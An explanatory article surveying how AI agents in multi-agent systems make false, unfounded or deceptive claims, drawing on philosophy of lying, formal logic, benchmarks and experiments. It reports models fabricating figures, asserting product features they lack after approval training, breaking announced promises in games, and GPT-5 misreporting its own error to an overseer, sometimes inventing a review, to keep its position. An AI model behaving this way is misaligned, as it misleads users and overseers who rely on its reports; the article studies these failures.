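# False and unfounded claims in systems of interacting AI agents, and the reasoning failures they cause

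## Lies, unfounded claims and honest errors: what an agent can do wrong when it asserts something

An AI agent is a program that receives messages, acts on them and sends messages to others. Today it usually runs on a large language model. Several agents working on one task form a multi-agent system. Because they divide the work, each agent gets most of its information from the others. Some of their statements are false, and some are made without evidence, even if they turn out to be true. Philosophers have long debated what separates a lie from other bad assertions, and logicians have turned parts of that debate into definitions that apply to software.

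Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, describe a team of four agents that writes financial reports. The first, a researcher, states that Boeing's cost of goods sold was 71.2 billion dollars, when the true figure is 63.1 billion. The second, an analyst, uses the false figure as given and computes a rise of 8.3 percent on the year before. A writer then turns both numbers into a sentence about "significant cost headwinds" and adds a cause, supply chain disruptions. The reviewer has no source documents and can check only whether the text is consistent with itself. Because it is, the reviewer praises the "sound reasoning" and approves the report. Singh and Pawar planted errors of this kind to measure how many reach the final report. No agent in this example lies, but the finished report still contains a false number, a false growth rate and an explanation for something that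 did not happen.

### Four arrangements of agents

Singh and Pawar's team of agents is a pipeline, in which each agent works from the output of the one before. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) treats this as the simple case and contrasts it with a hub, where a central agent splits the task, hands the pieces to workers and combines their results. Hubs and other centrally controlled designs dominated in 2025, at least among the published case studies on one software platform.

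Other systems have no central agent. In an all-to-all discussion, every agent reads what every other agent writes. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) describes this as the fully connected form of a decentralized system. The agents may hold different pieces of the evidence and have to pool them. In a debate, all the agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) uses a version in which three agents solve the problem independently, see all earlier answers, and settle the result by majority vote.

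What an agent cannot see depends on its position in the system. The analyst in the pipeline never sees the company's filing. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that workers under a hub generally cannot see the full task. The hub reads the workers' reports but not the material they read. In a discussion or debate, each agent sees everything the others say, but not necessarily what they looked at before saying it.

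An agent that rechecks everything its colleagues tell it repeats their work, and the reason for having a team was to divide that work. So agents take most claims on trust, often with little to base that trust on. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, for example, messages carry no confidence score and no provenance (a record of where a claim came from and what supports it).

That sentence is an assertion, a statement that the sender puts forward as true for others to rely on, and asserting carries a commitment. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may well be true, because whoever asserts the first half presents herself as believing it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the commitment as one to either believing the claim or having grounds for it. A speaker can have one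 without the other, and much of the disagreement over definitions is about which of them a bad speaker lacks.

### Lies and bullshit

The best-known account of assertions that break this commitment without being lies is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005). Frankfurt argues that a liar has to think she knows the truth, because she is steering the listener away from it, whereas a bullshitter pays no attention to the truth. His example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator does not much care what the audience believes about American history; he wants them to think him a patriot. What he says may even be correct. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be a perfect copy and is flawed only in how it was made. He also distinguishes bullshit from carelessness, since a person who slips up was at least trying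 to get things right.

The computer scientist Martin Caminada carried the distinction over to software agents in 2009. The definitions that Caminada offers in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* are short:

- Lie: A utters p, and A knows that not-p.
- Bullshit: A utters p, and A knows neither p nor not-p.

Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to the truth, while Caminada's has a gap in its knowledge and may still care a great deal about the truth. Caminada's version is more convenient for work on agents, because an engineer can find out which documents an agent had in its context, but no log records whether the agent cared about the truth.

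A drawback of this change is that, under Caminada's formulas, a statement cannot be both a lie and bullshit, since the speaker either knows that not-p or does not. Frankfurt himself came to think that a statement can be both. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, quote his later remark that advertisers decide what to say without caring what is true, and sometimes also know that what they say is false. Stokke and Fallis suggest a test for this indifference. Suppose Louise tells a customer that it always rains in Chicago in order to sell an umbrella. If she would say the same thing, for the same reason, whether she believed it or disbelieved it, the truth is not guiding her. The test is useful because it is based on how a speaker's statements would change and doesn't rely on a feeling of indifference.

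Caminada's third kind of dishonesty, deception, needs no false statement. Suppose you want a friend to visit for the weekend, so you tell him, truthfully, that the newspaper predicts good weather. You leave out that the newspaper's forecasts are notoriously bad and that the better forecast on television predicts rain. Your friend himself draws the false conclusion that the weather will be good. Caminada explains that this works because everyday reasoning relies on defaults that further information can overturn. In classical logic, a missing premise can only keep the listener from reaching a conclusion. But people who are told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, and they take it back only if they learn that Tweety is a penguin. If that fact is withheld, they are left with a false belief. Agents constantly summarize for one another, and every summary leaves something out, so a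 system of agents has many opportunities for deception by true statements, even when nobody plans it.

### Knowledge as the ability to defend a claim

Caminada's formula for bullshit wrongly covers some honest errors. Suppose an agent reads a carefully audited filing and repeats a figure from it that is a misprint. In the standard logic of knowledge, an agent can know only what is true, so this agent does not know that the figure is correct. It does not know that the figure is wrong either, so the formula classes its claim as bullshit.

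Caminada similarly objects that the standard notion of knowledge requires access to the truth, which nobody has on many questions. He therefore proposes a weaker notion, on which an agent knows p if it can defend an argument for p against criticism.

- A: Hortis Bank is close to bankruptcy, because of its mortgage-backed securities.
- B: The state will save Hortis, because the finance minister promised to.
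- C: Not even the state has the money to save Hortis.

Argument C attacks B, and B attacks A. We accept an argument if we reject everything that attacks it, and reject it if we accept anything that attacks it. Nothing attacks C, so we accept C. We therefore reject B, and since only B attacks A, we accept A.

Suppose different people have different arguments. Alex has only A, and Bob has all three. Both say that Hortis is close to bankruptcy, and when they say it, their statements are indistinguishable. Then Charles, who has A and B, brings up the minister's promise. Alex has no answer, but Bob replies with C and keeps his position. Bob therefore knows more than Alex, and Alex's claim is, in Caminada's phrase, "more BS" than Bob's, which makes bullshit a matter of degree. Caminada also accepts a result he calls controversial. Charles, who wrongly thinks the bank is safe, is more knowledgeable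 than Alex, who is right, because Charles has considered an objection that Alex has never heard of.

The same example also covers the other two kinds of dishonesty. If Bob said that one should reject A, he would be lying, since everything he has supports accepting it. He could also change Alex's mind without lying by passing on only B. The minister did make the promise, and with only A and B, Alex will conclude that the bank is safe.

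This is the most useful of the definitions for agents that pass reports to one another, because it ties the quality of a claim to something a second agent can test. But Caminada takes the arguments as given, and his procedure has no step for checking whether the minister made the promise. This is a problem with language models, which can write a plausible reply to almost any objection. A model that makes up C wins the exchange with Charles and counts as knowing. Its chain of replies therefore has to end in something the model did not write, such as a filing, a measurement or the output of a tool.

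### Belief, intention and half-truths

Caminada's definitions mention only a speaker. In *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, Heidenreich (2016) checked the formal definitions against the conditions that most philosophers put on lying. Heidenreich rejected Caminada's definition of a lie because it includes no addressee and no intention to deceive. Under that definition, an estate agent who names an absurd price as a joke would count as a liar. The definition that passed Heidenreich's check was an early version of one that Caminada later developed with two co-authors.

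*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) gives the full version, which uses three operators. $B_a p$ means that agent a believes p, $I_a p$ that a intends p, and $C_{ab}\,p$ that a communicates p to agent b. The paper uses these operators to define four kinds of dishonesty, as follows.

| Act | What it takes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | a tells b that p, believes p to be false, and intends b to believe p | $C_{ab}\,p \wedge B_a \neg p \wedge I_a B_b\, p$ |
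| Bullshit | a tells b that p, and believes neither p nor its opposite | $C_{ab}\,p \wedge \neg B_a p \wedge \neg B_a \neg p$ |
| Withheld information | a believes p, does not tell b, and intends b not to believe it | $\neg C_{ab}\,p \wedge B_a p \wedge I_a \neg B_b\, p$ |
| Half-truth | a sincerely tells b that p, expecting b to infer q, which a believes to be false and does not correct | $C_{ab}\,p \wedge B_a p \wedge I_a B_b\, p \wedge \neg B_a B_b\, q \wedge B_a B_b (p \rightarrow q) \wedge B_a \neg q \wedge \neg C_{ab} \neg q \wedge I_a B_b\, q$ |

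Sakama and colleagues give an example of a half-truth in which John truthfully tells his girlfriend Mary that he has got a permanent job, but does not mention that the company is nearly bankrupt. He hopes she will infer that he now has a stable income and agree to marry him. The researchers use the word "deception" only for attempts that succeed, so a lie that the listener sees through is still a lie but not deception.

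Because lying is defined by what the speaker believes rather than what she knows, a speaker who says something she believes to be false is lying even if it is true. A bullshitter may or may not intend the listener to believe the statement. For example, a consultant paid by the hour may not care which advice the client believes, as long as it sounds expert. Sakama and colleagues prove that any statement an agent makes in order to be believed must be sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit.

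Their results on combined statements matter for systems in which one agent gathers many statements together. A report that joins a sincere statement to an unfounded one is not sincere, and two unfounded statements can together amount to a lie. Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of two servers has failed but has no idea which. It tells the coordinator that the first has failed and, in a separate message, that the second has. It neither believes nor disbelieves either statement alone, but it believes that they are not both true. If it wants the coordinator to believe both, it has lied by the definitions in the table.

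The logic assumes that agents have perfect access to their own beliefs, and it follows as a theorem that anyone who bullshits believes that they are bullshitting. Language models probably do not meet this ideal. Much of the trouble with them is that they do not mark the sentences they have no basis for.

Sakama and colleagues define communication as sincere if the speaker believes what it says. This definition has the opposite gap from Caminada's first formula, because it doesn't require the speaker to have grounds for the belief. An agent that has somehow come to believe a figure it made up is therefore sincere. Language models seem to apply the same loose standard when they reason about speakers. Zheng and colleagues asked models what a speaker could say in various situations, including one where the evidence shows p and the speaker does not believe it. The models answered that she could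 assert not-p, which follows the rule "say what you believe" rather than the stricter rule "say what your evidence supports".

### False, unfounded, mistaken

A single filing can illustrate three cases that people often confuse. Suppose it gives Boeing's costs as $63.1 billion. An agent that writes $71.2 billion without opening the filing has made a false and unfounded claim. If it happens to write $63.1 billion without opening the filing, the claim is true but still unfounded. If the filing contains a misprint and the agent copies it faithfully, the claim is false, but the agent has made an honest mistake.

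Checking the claims against the truth catches the first and the third but misses the second, the lucky guess. Checking whether the agent consulted its source catches the first two but misses the misprint. The lucky guess is easy to overlook because nothing goes wrong that day, but the process that produced it has no connection with the filing and is likely to produce a different answer next time. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives an everyday example in which a chatbot without access to shipping data tells a customer that the package should arrive within three to five business days, which may well turn out to be true.

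A "hallucination" is any false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. The term describes only the output, so it does not distinguish between lies, unfounded claims and honest errors. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides hallucinations into two kinds. In an honest-mistake hallucination, the model relies on its internal picture of the facts, but that picture is wrong. In a bullshit hallucination, the model disregards its internal picture.

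The agents that produced the Boeing report went wrong in different ways. The researcher's figure of 71.2 billion was false and unfounded. The analyst's arithmetic was correct, and its growth rate was an honest mistake if it had reason to rely on the researcher. If it had no such reason, its claim was unfounded too. The writer cited supply chain disruptions, which appear in neither of the earlier steps as Singh and Pawar describe them, so it seems to have supplied a cause because reports of this sort usually contain one. The reviewer could vouch only for consistency, so a reader who took "sound reasoning" as approval of the numbers was relying on a check that nobody had made.

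### Can a language model lie or bullshit at all?

All of these definitions refer to what an agent knows, believes or intends, and many people doubt that a language model does any of these things. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) lays out the objection that assertion is intentional speech, so if a model has no intentions, its output is not assertion and can be neither a lie nor bullshit.

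Some researchers answer that models do have beliefs, or something close enough. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tries to measure a model's honesty separately from its accuracy, leaves the question open but counts an answer as a belief if it stays the same across many related questions. Larger models pass such consistency checks more often, so the case for beliefs gets stronger as models grow. Liang and colleagues use "effective belief" for how a model internally represents reality and "effective intent" for which outcomes it favours.

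The other answer doesn't depend on the model's mental states. When an airport loudspeaker announces a gate change, passengers learn the same thing whether an employee or a computer is speaking. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* suggests that the computer's output can be called a "quasi-assertion", but that the speaker's attitudes may play no part in how the listener gets knowledge from the message. DeVilling takes a similar position, denying that models have beliefs but still judging their outputs as claims to knowledge, based on the evidence the system had.

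This second answer is enough for the analyst agent that receives the figure of 71.2 billion. The analyst needs a figure that would have been different if the filing had contained a different one, whether or not the researcher agent believed it. This test is close to Stokke and Fallis's, but it replaces the speaker's beliefs with the facts. On this reading, bullshit is output that does not vary with the facts it purports to report, and looking for it does not require a theory of machine minds.

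Liang and colleagues built a measure along nearly these lines, the Bullshit Index. They ask a model multiple-choice questions and take the probability it assigns to a statement as its belief, then record whether it claims the statement is true when it talks to a user. The index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two. An index near 1 means the model's claims have almost nothing to do with its beliefs. An index near 0 means the two are closely correlated, positively if the model is honest and negatively if it systematically says the opposite of what it believes. This "belief" is only another output, which the researchers obtained by asking in a different way, but even someone who doubts that it is a real belief can accept the index as a measure of how far a model's claims to users depart from its answers under test.

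"Lie" is harder to define without referring to the agent's beliefs. A listener can judge a single statement without considering the speaker's aims, but must consider them to predict where the next false statement will occur, because a liar's false statements occur where they serve the liar, while unfounded claims may be wrong anywhere. It therefore makes sense to keep "lie" for cases with some evidence that the agent had the right answer, for example because it gives that answer consistently when asked in other ways.

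Philosophers disagree about whether lies or bullshit do more harm. Frankfurt called bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". Webber (2013) argues in *Liar!* that lies are worse, because once people catch a speaker lying they can trust nothing she asserts, whereas they can still trust a bullshitter not to say what he believes to be false. Webber concludes that people can expose a bullshitter by asking whether he believes what he has just said, since he must either admit that he does not or become a liar.

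That argument assumes that the speaker minds being caught in a lie and that the listener thinks to ask. On the speaker's side, DeVilling reports that in October 2024 a commercial model gave the time in Tokyo to the minute. When the user asked whether it was sure and pointed out that it had no real-time access, the model apologized and retracted the answer. It may have been candid, or it may have been agreeing with whatever the user said last.

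Experiments with Moore's odd sentence about the rain provide some evidence about the listener's side. Zheng and colleagues gave such sentences to twelve models, which mostly judged them odd. The oddness goes away when a pupil is only reading the first half off a worksheet, and the models accepted the sentences more often in that case, by 40 percentage points on average and by 53 when they reasoned before answering. But when asked which situations a speaker of the sentence might be in, the models included some in which, by their own earlier answers, no speaker would say it. In their reasoning traces, they recalled a known rule about the paradox but did not work out what the speaker must have seen or believed. Moore's sentences are rare in practice and very different from a cost figure in a financial report. If the habit carries over, though, an agent that reads "costs were 71.2 billion dollars"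 will not consider how the sender could have known.

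## Why agents assert what they do not know: incentives and measurements

Caminada explains dishonesty by what the speaker gains from it, using the example of a financial adviser. An adviser on commission does best by recommending whatever pays him most. He may lie to sell it, but he is more likely to deceive clients by mentioning only the true facts that favour it. If clients pay him by the hour instead, he has no incentive to deceive them, because he no longer cares which product they buy. But the hourly fee gives him an incentive to bullshit. He still has to seem worth the fee, and real expertise takes time and money to acquire. Clients mostly can't judge the advice they pay for, so an adviser who only appears well informed can charge as much as one who is. He may as well give the answer when he happens to know it, but when he doesn't, he gains by hiding that.

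A client who knows one part of a subject well can defend herself by checking what the adviser says about that part and assuming that the rest is about as good. Caminada suggests judging a magazine on international politics by what it prints about one's own country. The adviser's easiest response is to find out what clients are likely to know and be careful only about that. One such magazine opened an article with "may you live in interesting times", which it wrongly presented as a Chinese saying. Few of its Western readers would notice, and Caminada doubts that its editors would have risked the same mistake with an English proverb.

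Advisers also have a reason to repeat what everybody already believes. If they turn out to be wrong, they can say that nobody could have known, whereas an adviser who was wrong alone gets the blame. Well-known arguments therefore become better known, and rare ones disappear because nobody spends effort on them. This can produce a consensus whose members do not realise how little supports it. Caminada encountered this while campaigning about oil depletion. Officials kept citing forty years of proven reserves, a figure based on data from OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Almost none of them knew that in the 1980s OPEC had tied each member's production quota to the reserves it reported, without independent audits, so members gained by exaggerating. Iraq reported a round 100 billion barrels and later 112.5 billion. The officials could not judge this objection, so they fell back on the common view,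 hoping that better-informed people had shaped it, which Caminada thinks was rational.

The evidence here is one person's experience, and the argument assumes speakers who want fees and fear blame. Caminada hoped to test the argument with a simulation of clients and consultants. Sarkadi and Lewis (2024), in *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, later modelled how lies, bullshit and deception evolve in societies of agents. *The evolution of deception* studies deception under competitive pressure in public goods games, where each player gains by letting the others contribute. In evolutionary models, a strategy spreads because it does better than the alternatives, whatever its user wants or believes. Language models undergo a similar selection, since developers keep the versions that score well.

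### Tests that reward guessing

Many of those scores come from tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that such tests reward guessing. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above 0. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday will be right one time in 365. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

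Now let a wrong answer cost $k$ points. The expected score for answering becomes

$$p - k(1-p),$$

which is above zero only if $p > k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of 1, answering pays only above 50 percent confidence. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75 percent, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90 percent. So a test that wants answers only above a confidence of $t$ should charge $t/(1-t)$ for each error. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75 percent, but its own formula gives 3.) Under a penalty of 1, a random guess at a birthday loses almost a full point on average.

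Caminada's client pays for guesses because she cannot recognise them. A test grader has the answer key and can recognise every wrong guess, but still deducts no points for it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up facts. The researchers doubt that extra tests for hallucination will help much, because a model that stops guessing will lose points on all the other tests. A search engine gives models more information, but guessing still raises their expected score whenever the search finds nothing clear.

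Some of the errors date from before any test. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that it will make errors even if the text contains none. Their proof turns the model into a classifier, which counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts valid statements from errors badly will also produce errors of its own:

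$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of valid statements and errors ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The fraction is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors. It is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from actual frequencies, and pretraining tends to make it small.

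Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. A model's error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, is consistent with this result. It describes as well established that fabrication is concentrated on rare facts, and finds that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones. Fabrication is still avoidable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make anything up, though it would imitate human writing poorly.

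In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried the penalties on real models using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than its GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy, although o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. The researchers then added a simple safeguard to four stronger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated how the test would score errors and abstentions, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty.

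Telling the models about the penalty was not enough to stop them from guessing too often. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question. The models seem to have acquired most of their willingness to guess in training. How much of it comes from the scoring of tests is still unclear, because the mathematics shows only that guessing is the best policy under such scoring.

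### Training on human approval

Another likely source is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can be rated higher than an admission of ignorance. A rater who doesn't know the subject is in the same position as Caminada's client.

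Liang and colleagues measured what such training does, using their Bullshit Index. The index depends only on $r$, the correlation between a model's beliefs and its claims to users:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

In this formula, $\mu_1$ is the model's average belief in the statements it calls true, $\mu_0$ its average belief in those it calls false, $\sigma_p$ the standard deviation of its beliefs, and $q$ the share of statements it calls true. Suppose the model gives five statements a probability of 0.9 and five others 0.1. If it calls only the first five true, $r$ is 1 and the index is 0. If it also calls four of the unlikely ones true, $r$ drops to about 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67, although its beliefs have not changed.

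Training on approval had much the same effect. The researchers set up an online shop in which the assistant sees a list of product features and the customer sees only prices. The customer asks for a particular feature, and the list shows that the cheapest product has it, shows that it doesn't, or leaves it unspecified. They compared a small open model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. The table gives the share of replies that claimed the product had the feature.

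| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 on its scale from 0 to 1. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model stopped being committed to reporting the information it had, more than it became confused about the products. Its claims were bullshit in Caminada's sense when the table left a feature unspecified, and close to lies when the table showed that the feature was missing. A single reward for pleasing customers produced both, so bullshit and lying occur together more easily in a trained model than Caminada's two ways of paying an adviser would suggest.

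After training, customers gave more than 80 percent of replies the top rating, but deception harmed their purchases, especially when it used true statements. The loss associated with this kind of deception, on the researchers' scale of how well a purchase served the customer, rose from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss associated with unverified claims hardly changed.

Liang and colleagues also ran a test close to the case of the adviser on commission. Without any further training, they told several larger models to serve both the user and a company with its own interests. Unverified claims rose by about 26 percentage points for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These numbers are less reliable than those from the shop, because another model sorted the replies into kinds of bullshit, and people who did the same sorting agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. The shop results,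 however, come from small, older models whose training rewarded immediate satisfaction, whereas developers also use training to reduce false statements. They show that rewarding approval alone can lead a model to make claims it has no good reason to make, but the size of the increase may not carry over to current models.

The paper also gives index values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, which would mean almost complete indifference to the truth. The correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, match these values only if a decimal point is misplaced. The scenarios also all involved products with known flaws, and if a model's beliefs hardly vary from case to case, its claims will correlate weakly with them however honest it is.

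### How often leading models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis tests current models on factual questions from business, law, health, science, software engineering and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports a "hallucination rate" for each model, defined as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

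| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | maximum | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

Artificial Analysis published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and those for Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models at high effort in late October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*. The figure for Fable 5.2 follows from two others. The model answered 79 percent of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67. So it gave wrong answers to about 12 percent of the questions, out of the 21 percent it did not get right.

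Fable 5.2 answered 79 of every hundred questions correctly and about 12 incorrectly, so roughly 13 percent of its definite answers were wrong, not 57 percent. For an agent that has just received an answer, the share of definite answers that are wrong matters, not the hallucination rate, and the two measures can rank models differently. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a hallucination rate of only 8 percent. If a model with that rate knew the answers to ten questions in a hundred, it would get about seven of the other ninety wrong, and about 40 percent of its definite answers would be false.

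A model can also have a high hallucination rate without answering carelessly. A model that is 80 percent sure of each answer, and right 80 percent of the time, should answer every question even with a penalty of 3 points for each error. Its hallucination rate would still be 100 percent, because it never declined. The rate also counts honest mistakes together with pure guesses. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so by Kalai and colleagues' formula it rewards answering whenever confidence is above 50 percent. Fable 5.2 has the highest net score.

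Models still differ widely. When Gemini 4 Argon lacks an answer, it nearly always declines or gives a partial one, while GPT-6.2 Astra gives a wrong answer more often than not. Both are leading models from the same few months, so the gap probably owes more to how their developers trained them than to any limit of the technology. Gemini 4 Carbon's two rates suggest that the effort setting matters as well. Artificial Analysis reported a lowest rate of 17 percent on an earlier edition of the test, before the current models existed. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the fall from 17 to 4 percent is only a rough sign of progress.

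### Broken promises between agents

Researchers need a different kind of experiment to study deliberate falsehood, in which an agent can benefit from making a false statement. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six standard games from economics. Every player announces a move, sees what the others have announced, and then chooses its real move in private. On average, the models departed from their announced move in 56.6 percent of scenarios, ranging from 29 percent for the small model Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. They did this 73 percent of the time when it helped them without hurting the group, and 38 percent of the time when it helped them at the group's expense.

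It is less clear that these were lies. The researchers assigned the announcements and told each model that it had "publicly announced" the move. The model never chose to mislead anybody, and the prompt told it to maximize its payout. In one of the games, each of three players holds five tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the organisers multiply by 1.5 and divide equally. A token in the pool returns half a token to the player who gave it, so a player who cares only about its own payout should contribute nothing. GPT-5 broke its promise in 83 percent of cases. That is about the rate one would expect from a player that always contributes nothing, because five of the six possible announcements, from zero to five tokens, promise a contribution.

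If that is what GPT-5 did, its move did not depend on its announcement, and the other players could have learned nothing from what it had promised. This looks more like indifference than lying. Shi and colleagues reach a similar view after having GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most of the nine models, the reasoning in a majority of cases showed little or no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking a promise. However, the prompt had asked for only brief reasoning, so the lack of such signs is weak evidence about what the model took into account.

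Models that write their own messages seem to be more careful. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), agents played Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection by the rest of the crew. The agents deceived mainly by equivocating and less often by lying outright. They equivocated more under social pressure, but equivocating rarely helped them win. Checking only for false statements would miss much of this deception.

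### From single models to agents

Neither the guessing rates nor the shop results come from agents that were addressing other agents. AA-Omniscience tests a single model on separate factual questions, and the model can decline any of them. An agent in a pipeline more often gets a task, such as writing a report with a space for a cost figure, and leaving the space empty may look like failure. That could make the agent guess more often, although access to the right documents could have the opposite effect.

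Whether an agent reports truthfully may also depend on who receives the report. In *Do models lie more to other models*, a forum post, GPT-5 played an AI team leader whose own mistake had caused a failure. The team leader could lose its position by admitting the mistake, and the prompt made clear that the overseer would accept its report without an audit. GPT-5 misreported its part in 94 percent of runs when the overseer was another AI and in 56 percent when it was a human. When it deceived a human overseer, it only left things out, but about half of its deceptive reports to an AI overseer went further, for example by inventing a review that had never taken place.

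The experimenter then kept the AI overseer and varied only whether the director, who had passed on the request and would never read the report, was an AI or a human. GPT-5 deceived in 45 of 50 runs with an AI director and in 29 of 50 with a human one. Since the reader of the report was an AI in both cases, GPT-5 seems to have responded to whether a human was involved in the process. If this holds more widely, tests in which a model believes it is dealing with a human will understate how often it deceives other agents. But the result covers one model in situations where honesty threatened its position, and the experimenter could not extend it to newer models because Claude 4.7 and GPT-5.5 too often recognised that they were being tested.

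## What an unreliable report is worth to a decision-maker

Suppose a coordinating agent knows that one of two servers, A and B, has failed, but has no idea which. It asks a second agent whether it was A. The second agent knows the answer with probability $k$. When it doesn't know, it tosses a coin and reports the result in the same words it would use if it knew. It is right whenever it knows and half the time when it doesn't, so its accuracy is

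$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = \frac{1+k}{2}.$$

With $k = 0.6$, the agent is right 80 percent of the time. In every hundred answers, sixty are right because the agent knew, twenty are right by luck, and twenty are wrong. The coordinator can't tell these three groups apart.

How far should an answer of "A" move the coordinator? That depends on how often the agent would give this answer if A had failed, compared with how often it would give it if B had failed. Statisticians call the quotient a likelihood ratio:

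$$\frac{(1+k)/2}{(1-k)/2} = \frac{1+k}{1-k}$$

The coordinator multiplies its earlier odds by this ratio. For $k = 0.6$ the ratio is 4, so even odds become 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance of A. If earlier evidence had made B nine times as likely as A, the same answer would raise the chance of A from 10 percent to only 31 percent. For $k = 0$, the agent only tosses coins. It names the right server half the time, but the ratio is 1, so its answers leave the odds unchanged and are worth nothing to the coordinator.

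A liar's report can be much more useful. Suppose the second agent always knows which server failed and always names the other one. A coordinator that has recognised the pattern restarts the server the agent did not name, and is never wrong. In general, an agent that is right 20 percent of the time is as informative as one that is right 80 percent of the time, provided the listener knows which one it is hearing from. If the coordinator thinks the agent is equally likely to be an honest expert or a constant liar, the report gives it no information and the ratio is 1 again.

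This also works only because there are two servers. *Lying, more or less* (Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, 2020) quotes Montaigne's complaint that the reverse of truth has "a hundred thousand forms". A known liar who gives Boeing's costs as 71.2 billion dollars has ruled out one figure and left all the others open. So the arithmetic supports Frankfurt's view that bullshit is worse than lying, but only for yes-or-no questions and listeners who already know which kind of speaker they are hearing.

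### When "I don't know" is worth more than an answer

Now give the coordinator something to gain and lose. Restarting the failed server earns 1. Restarting the healthy one interrupts everybody's work and costs 4. Doing nothing earns 0. If the second agent has $k = 0.6$ and guesses when it doesn't know, a coordinator that acts on every answer earns on average

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 4 = 0,$$

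the same as if it had never asked. If the agent instead says "I don't know" whenever it doesn't, the coordinator acts on 60 answers in a hundred, all of them right, and earns 0.6 on average. The agent knows exactly as much in both cases.

With a general cost $c$ for an error, acting on every answer earns $(1+k)/2 - c(1-k)/2$ from the guessing agent and $k$ from the candid one. Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of guessing:

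$$\frac{(1-k)(1-c)}{2}$$

This is positive only if $c$ is below 1, meaning that an error does less harm than a success does good. In that case, a guess is better than nothing, however little the agent knows.

| Cost of an error | Average gain if the agent guesses | Average gain if it says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
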